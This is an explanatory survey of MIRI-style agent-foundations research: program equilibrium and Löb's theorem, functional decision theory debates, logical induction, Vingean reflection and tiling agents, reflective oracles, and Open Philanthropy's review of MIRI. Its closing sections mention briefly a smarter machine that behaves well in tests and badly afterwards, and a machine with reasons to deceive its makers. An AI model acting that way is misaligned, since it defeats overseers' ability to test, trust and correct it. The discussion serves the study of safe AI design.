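Proof works better in a setting where programs can read each other's source code. The simplest way for them to cooperate safely is to cooperate only with exact copies. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* points out that adding a single comment to one program's code breaks this arrangement. Simulating the opponent does not work either, since two programs that simulate each other never finish.

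Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and otherwise defects. When two FairBots play each other, whether each cooperates depends on what it can prove about the other, so it isn't obvious that either will find a proof.

Löb's theorem settles the matter. It concerns formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. This is surprising because the condition sounds like something one could say about any statement. In fact the system can establish it only for statements that it can prove anyway. (The theorem also makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that reasons as it does.)

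Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If P were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true. This argument can be carried out within the formal system, so the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P, and with enough time both searches succeed. The two programs need not share a programming language, or even use exactly the same formal system.

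As long as its formal system proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 points when it could have earned 5 by defecting. A variant called PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and other PrudentBots pass, and PrudentBot cooperates with them.

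The second search needs a slightly stronger system, ordinary arithmetic plus an axiom that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector requires proving that FairBot will find no false proof that the defector cooperates. Ordinary arithmetic cannot prove this because it cannot prove its own consistency.

Barasz and colleagues say that this does not show that rational agents will cooperate in general. The programs exchange source code perfectly and may need impractically long computations. No program is best against all opponents, since an opponent can always punish some arbitrary feature of a program's code. FairBot also follows a fixed rule without calculating what it would earn by defecting, so its success does not supply the missing theory of counterfactuals.

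### Functional decision theory and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) brought these ideas to philosophers in *Functional Decision Theory*. Their agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results. They compare the agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If the answer to 6288 + 1048 were different, both displays would be different, although neither causes the other. A shared upbringing or a gene that merely correlates with a choice computes nothing about the choice, so the agent holds it fixed. In principle this answers the question about the 98 per cent copy, because the answer depends on whether the match comes from a shared computation.

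The central example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both. An agent using causal decision theory takes both, since the money is already in place. An agent using functional decision theory imagines the prediction changing with its decision. It expects $990,000 from taking only the closed box and $11,000 from taking both, so it leaves the second box.

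The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he objects that the theory gives absurd advice to somebody who is already in trouble. He argues that a blackmail victim who can prevent ruin by paying $1 once should pay, even though people who refuse are blackmailed less often. William MacAskill gives a more extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb in Left because she expected the agent to take Right. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes Left and burns to death, because if its algorithm chose Left, the predictor would almost certainly have left out the bomb.

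Abram Demski, who had commented on MacAskill's draft, replied that one should judge the policy by the odds before the prediction. An agent that takes Left saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, and complaining about the bomb is like complaining about a good bet after losing it. By this standard, Left is better unless avoiding the death is worth more than $10²⁶. The two sides disagree about whether to evaluate an act by what the agent now knows or by the policy it belongs to, and Schwarz concedes that neither can prove its case from neutral premises. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, an essay from July 2026, calls the debate an impasse and proposes reading the theory as a theory of commitments.

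The reply is stronger for a designer than for the agent facing the bomb. But Schwarz and MacAskill point out that a designer has other options. Schwarz would build a causal agent that cares about others and has enough pride to refuse blackmail. MacAskill would keep causal decision theory and apply it to dispositions as well as acts, so that defecting can be the right act even when being a cooperator is the right disposition. They also dispute that functional agents do better, since that depends on the environment and on how performance is measured. In Schwarz's example, a functional agent knows that having children will make it miserable and believes that its father faced the same choice using the same theory. It has children anyway, because if the theory advised against it, the agent would probably not exist.

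The more damaging objection for the agenda is that the theory is incomplete. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. Whether it runs the same algorithm as ours depends on what its users take the sign to mean, so there may be no fact about which predictors share the agent's algorithm. Demski accepts that this is a serious challenge but thinks other theories face it too, because an agent using causal decision theory also needs someone to supply its causal graph. Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding the graph of logical dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

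### Attempts at a formal theory

Nobody has since produced a satisfactory general formalization of logical counterfactuals. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) shows how functional decision theory would work once somebody has drawn the logical links, but concludes that drawing them requires something like a formal theory of logical causality. Meulemans and colleagues likewise write the relations between agents into their model by hand. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once can then be an equilibrium, but their definition doesn't determine which relations are correct.

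Another approach assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, so that an agent can be uncertain about its own output and condition on it. This brings back some of the trouble with evidential reasoning. According to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, such an agent may want to commit to a choice that it knows it will not make later, which means it would rather use a different decision theory. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in real situations and differ only in some hypothetical ones, but it does not give a complete construction. *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* rejects the concept of logical counterfactuals altogether.

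Even the older theories remain in dispute. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) offers new definitions of evidential and causal decision theory and proposes another rival to them. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends taking both boxes, and argues that if the wealth of one-boxers counts against causal decision theory, it counts equally against functional decision theory in the paper's realistic version of Newcomb's problem.

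## Reasoning about unproved statements and about smarter successors

An agent can know all of a program's code and still not know what the program will output, because running it would take too long. Soares and Fallenstein call such an agent logically uncertain. They give the example of a box with one chute where a ball goes in and two where it may come out. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, a complicated chain of levers and ramps. A reasoner who doesn't know which machine is in the box can express that uncertainty in ordinary probabilities. But standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner who knows the machine also knows where the ball will come out, because the machine's design logically determines the exit. A real reasoner may be unable to work out the exit even with the complete blueprint.

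This assumption, called logical omniscience, has odd consequences. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) considers the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory requires a conclusion to be at least as probable as whatever implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

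Soares and Fallenstein expect a smarter-than-human machine to do nearly all its reasoning under logical uncertainty, since it would have to judge the effects of plans and software too complex to work through in full. They also think that naturalized induction and a theory of counterfactuals depend on a good account of such reasoning.

### Impossible possibilities and logical priors

The usual approach gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language. One such sentence might state that the ball leaves by the upper chute. In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined what it means for such probabilities to be coherent. Relative to a set of axioms, they must satisfy three conditions:

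P(φ) = 1 if the axioms prove φ

P(φ) = 0 if the axioms refute φ

P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) if the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true

Coherent probabilities amount to a distribution over complete, consistent theories, each of which makes every sentence either true or false. A limited reasoner cannot have coherent probabilities, because it would need to know every theorem. The agenda's problem of impossible possibilities is how a limited reasoner can approximate them.

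Soares and Fallenstein suggest that a reasoner could consider any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far, and drop it when a contradiction turns up. Suppose the reasoner is considering two sentences, "the ball leaves by the upper chute" and "the seventh lever tips left". It gives each of the four possible assignments of true and false a probability of 1/4. It then works out from the blueprint that if the seventh lever tips left, the ball must leave by the upper chute, which eliminates one assignment. The ball leaves by the upper chute in two of the remaining three, so the probability of that sentence rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the reasoner has observed nothing new.

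The starting weights of 1/4 were arbitrary, and the problem of logical priors is how to choose them well. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive prior in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in the same year that no computable process can approximate it. Their result applies to any prior that is even weakly coherent and has certain desirable properties. One is that the reasoner is never completely certain of a statement it can neither prove nor refute. Another is that its confidence in a claim of the form "every x has this property" approaches 1 as it sees more and more, and eventually all, of the claim's instances.

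The conflict is easiest to see for a fully coherent reasoner. It is certain of every true statement about particular numbers, because arithmetic proves them all. If it always generalizes correctly, it also becomes certain of every true statement of the form "for every x", then of truths built from those, and eventually of every truth of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic can pick out exactly the truths of arithmetic. If a computable process could converge on those truths, such a formula would exist, so no computable process can. A method that a computer can run must therefore give up either full coherence or always generalizing correctly.

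### Prices instead of proofs

Garrabrant and colleagues, all then at MIRI, gave up the guarantee of generalizing. Their method, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.7 is a price of 70 cents. Each day the reasoner publishes prices, and a theorem-prover adds to a list of proved sentences. Traders then buy and sell at those prices.

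A trader's net worth is uncertain while some of the sentences it has traded are undecided. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value its holdings in every assignment of truth values still consistent with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, never fall below some fixed floor but have no ceiling. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. "Efficiently computable" means that the time the trader needs to choose its strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the method, notes that this particular limit isn't crucial.

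Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the theorem-prover first proves it on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. By day 9 it has spent $4.50 on shares that could still be worthless, given the theorems proved so far. On day 10 it owns ten shares worth $10 that cost $5, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that. It never risked more than $4.50 and its profits grow without limit, so this market fails the criterion.

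A similar trader forces the market to price theorems highly before anyone proves them. Take a sequence of theorems φₙ that are easy to write down but harder and harder to prove, and suppose the market keeps pricing φₙ at 80 cents on day n. The trader buys one share, waits for the proof, collects $1, and only then buys a share in the latest theorem. It never has more than 80 cents at risk and gains 20 cents each time. To avoid unlimited losses, the market must make the price of φₙ on day n approach $1 as n grows, even if the proof of φₙ won't arrive for another trillion days.

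Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next ones. When an efficient trader could find no pattern to use, the market's prices approach the frequency with which statements of that kind are true. For example, if the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

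A trader can also profit without interpreting the sentences. Suppose φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30, and the theorem-prover proves that at least one is true. Ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10. Buying them corrects an inconsistency in the prices, and the market can combine many such corrections from traders that each detect only one pattern.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

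Some sentences traded in the market are about the market's own prices. One example is "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A share is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and nothing otherwise. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold otherwise would profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues prevent this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then do neither at some price in between. For a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the price approaches 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be below 50 cents.

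The algorithm lists every efficient trader and gives each one a series of budgets. It weights the kth trader with a budget of b dollars by 2^(−k−b), then adds up all the weighted trades to form a single combined trader. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, however the undecided sentences turn out. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the trades vary continuously with the prices.

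The combined trader can therefore gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1, over all days. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the combined trader would make a fixed fraction of them, and the budgets would limit its losses from all the other traders to $2. Its profits would then be unlimited too, which contradicts the $1 limit. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

### What holds only in the limit

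Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from logically uncertain reasoning, and prove that their method satisfies versions of 12. For example, its prices converge, and their limits are coherent. The method doesn't generalize in Gaifman's sense, run efficiently, or select which questions are worth working on. They leave open how well it handles logical counterfactuals, which concern what would follow from a falsehood. An earlier algorithm by Demski also became coherent in the limit, so the main advance is that a logical inductor learns patterns before proofs are found.

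Nearly all of these guarantees concern what happens as the number of days goes to infinity. The criterion places no limit on how bad the prices can be on any finite set of days. A market that priced "1 + 1 = 3" at 99 cents for its first billion days could still satisfy the criterion.

No one can calculate in general how long to wait, either. Suppose a computable rule gave, for every sentence, a day by which its price would be above 99 cents if it were a theorem, and similar deadlines for 99.9 cents and so on. One could then test whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching for its price to miss a deadline. The test would always end in a proof or a missed deadline, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem stays below $1 by some fixed amount in the limit. But no program can decide in every case whether a sentence is a theorem of arithmetic, so the rule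 can't exist.

The algorithm is also extremely slow. It finds its prices by brute force, and to enforce the budgets it considers every assignment of truth values that the proved theorems allow. With 30 independent sentences, there are more than a billion assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't meant for practical use, and they compare it to Solomonoff induction, which is also impractical but has influenced methods that people use. It answers much of what the agenda asked about logical uncertainty as a description of good reasoning, but it doesn't give an engineer any assurance about how a given machine will reason at a given time.

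### Why a parent can't simulate its successor

Soares and Fallenstein think people are more likely to build a machine that later designs or becomes a superintelligence than to specify a superintelligence directly. The result then depends on how well the first machine judges its successors. They compare a military drone with an AI general that has to run an entire war. Engineers can use existing methods to check that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but the general is supposed to come up with strategies that nobody foresaw.

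A parent can't check a smarter successor by working out what it would do in every situation, because if the parent could do that, the successor wouldn't be any smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a smarter agent without working out its actions in advance. It is the subject of a paper by Fallenstein and Soares that MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced.

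People already do this in narrow domains. *Vingean reflection*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of Deep Blue. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make against the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched for moves. This gave them good reason to believe that it would try to win and would be good at it. Vingean reflection is the problem of how a machine can reach a similar conclusion about another machine that may think about everything the first one does, including how to build further machines.

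### The Löbian obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares study this problem in formal logic because engineers use it when they need very high confidence, as with autopilot software. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe an agent that acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the chain of agents that should result, in which each agent proves that creating the next one achieves the goal. However, even the first agent cannot prove this about its successor.

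Let the parent and its successor both use a formal system T, which contains ordinary arithmetic. Creating the successor is itself an action, so the parent needs a proof in T that it is safe. It can't list the successor's future actions, so it has to prove the following for every action b:

(1) If the successor does b, then b is safe.

The parent has read the successor's code and knows that it acts only on proofs. It can therefore prove:

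(2) If the successor does b, then T proves that b is safe.

To get from (2) to (1), it needs a third statement:

(3) If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove (3) for a given action only if it can also prove outright that the action is safe, even though (3) only expresses trust in the system that the parent itself uses. If T proved (3) for every action, it would prove every action safe, including blowing up the laboratory. A parent using a sound system therefore can't prove (3) in general, and can approve the successor only by checking its actions one by one, which the Vingean principle rules out.

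Ideally, the parent would reason that its own methods are sound, that the successor uses the same methods, and that the successor's conclusions are therefore sound. A person would find this argument convincing, but in this setting a parent that can make it can also prove falsehoods.

### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest solution is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T. But the chain ends there, and each generation must reason in a weaker system than the one before, which is the opposite of what self-improvement should achieve.

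Fallenstein found a way for both agents to use the same system, which is arithmetic with an added symbol κ that stands for some unspecified whole number. If the successor proves that a plan is safe for κ steps, the parent may conclude only that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. Losing that step blocks Löb's argument, which works only if the parent can recover exactly what the successor proved. However, the guarantee covers only a finite, unspecified number of steps.

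*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, attributes the difficulty to the parent having to affirm in advance every judgement that another agent will ever make. Accepting that the other agent has correctly approved one particular action is easier. The paper suggests letting the second agent think but not act, for instance by limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. It also replaces truth with a weaker notion, assertibility, so that a system can affirm its own soundness in a limited sense.

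*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the logic of belief instead. Its agents never believe contradictions and need strong evidence for what they believe, but they don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem doesn't follow in this logic. The logic may describe human belief fairly well, but it is less useful for an agent whose confidence comes from formal proof, because provability in arithmetic satisfies the rules from which Löb's theorem follows.

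In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor examines a program that accepts any successor it can prove safe. The program can't prove that it is safe itself, so it would not accept a copy of itself. A small change to its rule for accepting successors fixes this.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects to the whole approach because an agent that proves things about the world must start from arbitrary assumptions about which worlds are probable. Its proofs about the world are therefore no more reliable than statistical estimates. This is correct about the physical world, but the obstacle is in the step from a successor's proof to its conclusion, and it would remain even if the agent's assumptions were perfect.

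### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also trust its successors too much. In a puzzle Yudkowsky described in 2013, an agent's only goal is for somebody to press a button, today or later. It acts only on proofs, and it puts off pressing the button whenever it can prove that waiting will still achieve the goal.

Suppose the agent can get around the Löbian obstacle and fully trust its successor, which is the same agent tomorrow. Today's agent knows that tomorrow's agent will act only if it has proved that its action leads to someone pressing the button. Today's agent concludes that someone will press the button whatever tomorrow's agent does, so it can safely wait. Every later agent reasons the same way about its own successor, so nobody ever presses the button, although each agent has proved that somebody will.

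Any scheme that allows this argument lets agents prove something false. The descending chain of systems doesn't allow it. An agent that starts with T₂ can delegate twice, but the agent that uses plain T can't prove that its successor would press the button, so it must press the button itself. The button gets pressed because each generation uses a weaker system than the last, which had looked like a defect. A good solution has to let an agent trust its successors enough to build them, but not so much that every generation relies on the next for a guarantee that none of them provides.

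### Trust without proof

Soares and Fallenstein warn that many of the difficulties Löb's theorem creates for agents that insist on proof carry over to early probabilistic logics, even though the theorem itself doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013.

Logical inductors avoid some of them. A logical inductor working from the axioms of arithmetic never becomes certain that those axioms are consistent, which arithmetic itself can't prove. The price of "arithmetic is consistent" stays strictly between $0 and $1, even in the limit. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor eventually believes, on each day n, that no proof of a contradiction is shorter than f(n) symbols. It learns from experience to trust its axioms for proofs of any length that anyone could examine.

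It also learns to trust its own future judgement. Roughly, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

If the inductor supposes that it will later assign φ a probability above 95 per cent, then under that supposition it already assigns φ at least about 95 per cent. As Vingean reflection requires, it can do this without calculating its later beliefs. The theorem blurs the threshold slightly to allow for paradoxical sentences, such as "my future probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". Given that the future probability will be at least 0.5, this sentence is false, and the inductor rightly assigns it a lower probability than it will later. Given only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, the inductor assigns the sentence about 0.5.

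This theorem is about beliefs. An inductor has no goals and takes no actions, so the theorem can't show that a later version would still pursue the same goal. It also concerns the inductor's own later prices, whereas a parent may want to build a successor with a different design. According to his page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Abram Demski is studying when one inductor should trust another. In this work, one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents progress in AI.

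The self-trust guarantee is weakest where a parent system would need it most, in deciding whether to switch on a particular successor. Self-trust holds over long sequences of similar questions, with errors that eventually vanish. But the parent makes this decision once, on a particular day, and the theorem allows any error on that day.

### Agents that leave themselves alone

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) turn from beliefs to decisions. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so the pattern repeats over time like tiles across a floor. Their agents maximize expected utility using Wei Dai's updateless decision theory.

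Their first theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. They assume results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on whether it rewrote itself to behave that way. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that does not, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles every future action and no version of the agent has to trust another.

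Dai's earlier version of the theory chooses one action at a time, which allows for trust but also for failures of coordination. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice. It forgets its first choice before making the second, but is told which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes there is a 90 per cent chance that it presses red on the other attempt, its expected payoff is $4.50 for red and $1 for green. It therefore presses red, although it would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

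Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption and prove that this agent, too, never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent only has to know that its decision rule will choose its later action, not which action that will be. But the theorem also relies on the strong assumptions that each self-modification can change only one response and that the agent's estimate of how good its later choice will be is at least as high as if it already knew the best option. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

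*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this last assumption. If the agent's estimate falls short by at most ε, the agent never prefers a self-modification by more than ε. This helps only if the error shrinks towards zero for all possible self-modifications together as the agent learns.

The natural next step would be to give these agents the beliefs of a logical inductor, but this raises two problems. First, an updateless agent acts on what it would have wanted before it learned anything, and an inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, so they are a poor basis for permanent commitments. Second, the agent's policy has to specify what to do in each possible state of belief, but a sentence listing all of an inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any sentence to which it has yet given a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor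 that deals with the second problem. Demski and colleagues only conjecture that further conditions would lead to a satisfactory theorem.

Some researchers doubt that this problem has to come first. One commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's invitation to work on tiling, agrees that the problem matters for a system that improves itself to superintelligence, but would rather study systems whose learning algorithm stays fixed while what they learn becomes very powerful. That would avoid much of the difficulty, provided that the system doesn't change its learning algorithm or build another system with a different one.

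### Reflective oracles

Another line of work sets aside limits on computing power and studies how equally capable agents can reason about one another. It uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that MIRI researchers used in 2015 to extend AIXI. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) defines a reflective oracle as one that a program can ask whether a program T, which may itself use the oracle, outputs a 1 with probability greater than p. If T always finishes, the oracle answers yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

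The oracle's randomness prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the borderline case where a random answer is allowed. Continuous trading prevents the same kind of contradiction in a logical inductor by letting the price of a paradoxical sentence settle at the borderline.

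Such oracles exist, and some are limit computable, which means that a program can keep revising its guess at each answer and will eventually settle on the correct one, though nobody can tell when it has. Wyeth and Hutter consider this the main attraction of the approach, because a program can then approximate an agent that uses the oracle, and the approximation improves the longer the program runs.

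*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies these oracles to a problem in game theory. An agent learning about other players should start with a set of possible players that includes the real ones. This is hard to arrange when the others are learning about the agent in the same way, but agents that share a reflective oracle can all belong to the same set. The paper also constructs an agent that predicts its own behaviour and has consistent beliefs about its own policy, answering a question left open by earlier work on a self-predicting version of AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a similar device, which answers with a universal learner's predictions, exists for their embedded agents.

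Kusum's results are about prediction. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn a partial rule, such as "every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it", when the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. Kusum proves that a version with a reflective oracle always learns such rules. The proof compares the predictor with a rival that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor on odd ones. The predictor's forecasts are computable with the oracle, so the rival is one of the predictor's hypotheses. This limits the rival's total advantage over the predictor, measured in natural logarithms of probability, to at most (K + C) × ln 2, where K is the length of the rival's description in bits and C is a constant.

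If K + C is 20, for example, the limit is about 13.9. Each time the predictor gives the correct even bit a probability of 0.9 or less, it falls behind by at least 0.105, so this can happen at most 131 times, however long the sequence is and whoever chooses the odd bits. Unlike the guarantees for logical inductors, this one limits the total number of mistakes, but it doesn't specify when they will occur.

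These results show that agents can reason consistently about themselves and their equals. They don't cover Vingean reflection, because agents with unlimited computing power that all consult the same oracle have no smarter successor to build. For the same reason, Wyeth and Hutter think it is unclear how such an agent would treat an opportunity to improve itself.

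## Whether safe AI needs a theory of reliable agents

Soares and Fallenstein argued that people cannot judge whether a practical system is safe without a theory of ideal agents. They did not expect engineers to put idealized reasoners into working systems.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a machine more intelligent than its makers may find plans the makers never imagined, much as Layzell's search found a radio, so it may behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Because such a machine could do catastrophic damage, they hold that even extensive testing is not enough if only a gut feeling supports trusting the system outside the tests. They also demand a formal understanding, which consists of a precise statement of the problem the system has to solve and an explanation of why this particular system should solve it. Theorists cannot give the explanation until there is a system to explain,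 but they can work on the statement of the problem before then.

Developers may not gain this understanding by default, because engineers have often built things before anyone had a theory of them. A developer might reach superintelligence using causal decision theory, under which an agent defects against its own copies, and rules of thumb for logical uncertainty that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Soares and Fallenstein thought it unlikely that anyone could then align the resulting system. In the original text, they wrote that where mistakes can kill people it is crucial "that the theory come first". In the revised text, they called only for "certain theoretical insights", which is easier to defend but leaves open how much theory is enough.

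Soares and Fallenstein expect AI systems to do much of the work eventually, but not to develop the missing theory. It is unsafe to ask a machine that has reasons to deceive its makers to design one without such reasons. It is also risky to hand over a task before understanding it. For example, someone who doesn't know Bayesian probability theory can't ask a machine for better approximations to it, only for good ways to revise beliefs, and has little means of judging the answer.

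This last argument is weaker for mathematics that people have already stated precisely. A proof-checking program can verify a proof whatever the goals of the machine that found it, so people could safely delegate proving a theorem about self-modifying agents. They would still have to decide whether the theorem's assumptions fit a real machine.

### Poe and Shannon

Soares and Fallenstein use chess to show what a missing theory looks like. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine that Johann Maelzel exhibited. Poe compared it with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. Each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, so gears can carry it out. In chess no move follows necessarily from the position, and even if the machine's own moves did, its opponent's would not. Poe concluded that no mere machine could play chess.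 (The Turk did have a human player inside, but the general conclusion was wrong.)

Shannon's perfect player removes the difficulty. Give a finished game the value 1 if the program has won, 0 if it has drawn and −1 if it has lost. The value V of any earlier position then depends on the positions that can come next:

V(position) = the largest V among the next positions, if the program is to move

V(position) = the smallest V among the next positions, if the opponent is to move

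Suppose the program can either attack or defend. If it attacks, the opponent has one reply that loses and another that wins. If it defends, every reply leads to a draw. The attack is worth −1, because a perfect opponent will find the winning reply, and the defence is worth 0, so the program defends. A machine can make this comparison even if the position doesn't determine either player's move.

A practical chess program looks only some moves ahead and estimates the values of the positions it reaches. Shannon's theory defines those values, though it doesn't supply the estimates, so a programmer can say exactly what it would mean for an estimate to be wrong. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to be able to do the same for general intelligence.

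An early reader of the agenda objected that building bridges and aircraft took experiments as well as theory, because the basic laws did not settle how materials and air would behave. The reader also doubted that there is any ideal for intelligence to approximate, since a human mind seems to be a shifting collection of rules of thumb and ways of learning new ones. Soares agreed that practical work was necessary and that a real machine would have to keep learning new methods. But he replied that anyone who could build such a machine with limited computing power should be able to say how to build one with unlimited power, which is an easier problem, and that he had seen no solution to it that would work reliably.

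Deep learning has since weakened that reply, because developers have made capable systems by training large networks without being able to state the ideal procedure that the networks approximate. The claim about safety is separate, and chess is a poor guide to it because the rules define a win exactly and a program with bad estimates visibly loses games.

### Four tests for a problem

The agenda leaves out some work that matters for safety, because Soares and Fallenstein mainly chose problems that met four conditions. A problem had to be tractable, meaning concrete enough for immediate progress. It had to be uncrowded, which excluded program verification because many researchers were already studying it, though they call it crucial for very reliable software. It had to be focused, meaning useful for aligning systems in particular and not just for making them intelligent. And it had to be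 something people could not safely delegate to AI. Computer vision fails this last condition, since a machine with almost any goal has reason to improve its own vision.

Decision theory and logical uncertainty meet the condition of focus least clearly. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that some people thought these topics sounded like general AI theory and expected more work on constraining AI or teaching it values. They answer that a theory of ideal reasoning might help anyone build intelligent systems, but would make it "drastically" ("markedly" in the revised text) easier to build aligned ones.

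None of the four conditions requires that alignment be impossible without a solution. Tractability and crowding concern where a small group's effort would help most. A problem could meet all four conditions and turn out not to matter, and a vital problem could fail them because other people were already working on it. The claim that safe AI needs this research therefore has to depend on the argument about testing and theory.

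### Open Philanthropy's reviews

In 2016 Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research before deciding whether to give it a grant. MIRI picked five papers or results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Four concerned logical uncertainty and one concerned reasoning about one's own computations, so the sample included nothing on decision theory or on agents that are part of the world they reason about. Four technical advisers took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. Each of the four written papers went to two of these advisers for review. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and the programme officer Daniel Dewey reviewed it. Dewey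 also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda as a whole, and the staff and advisers then met for a day.

Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on proof software that reasons about its own logic. Together, the five items seemed comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

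MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. Since MIRI expected the same reaction either way, its prediction does not rebut their verdict, but it is a fair reason to doubt how well anyone could judge such unusual work from a few papers.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000 instead of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Its reasons had little to do with the papers. It was unsure of its assessment, and it wanted more people and more varied approaches in a neglected field. It also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early, and thought the newer machine-learning agenda might lead to better research.

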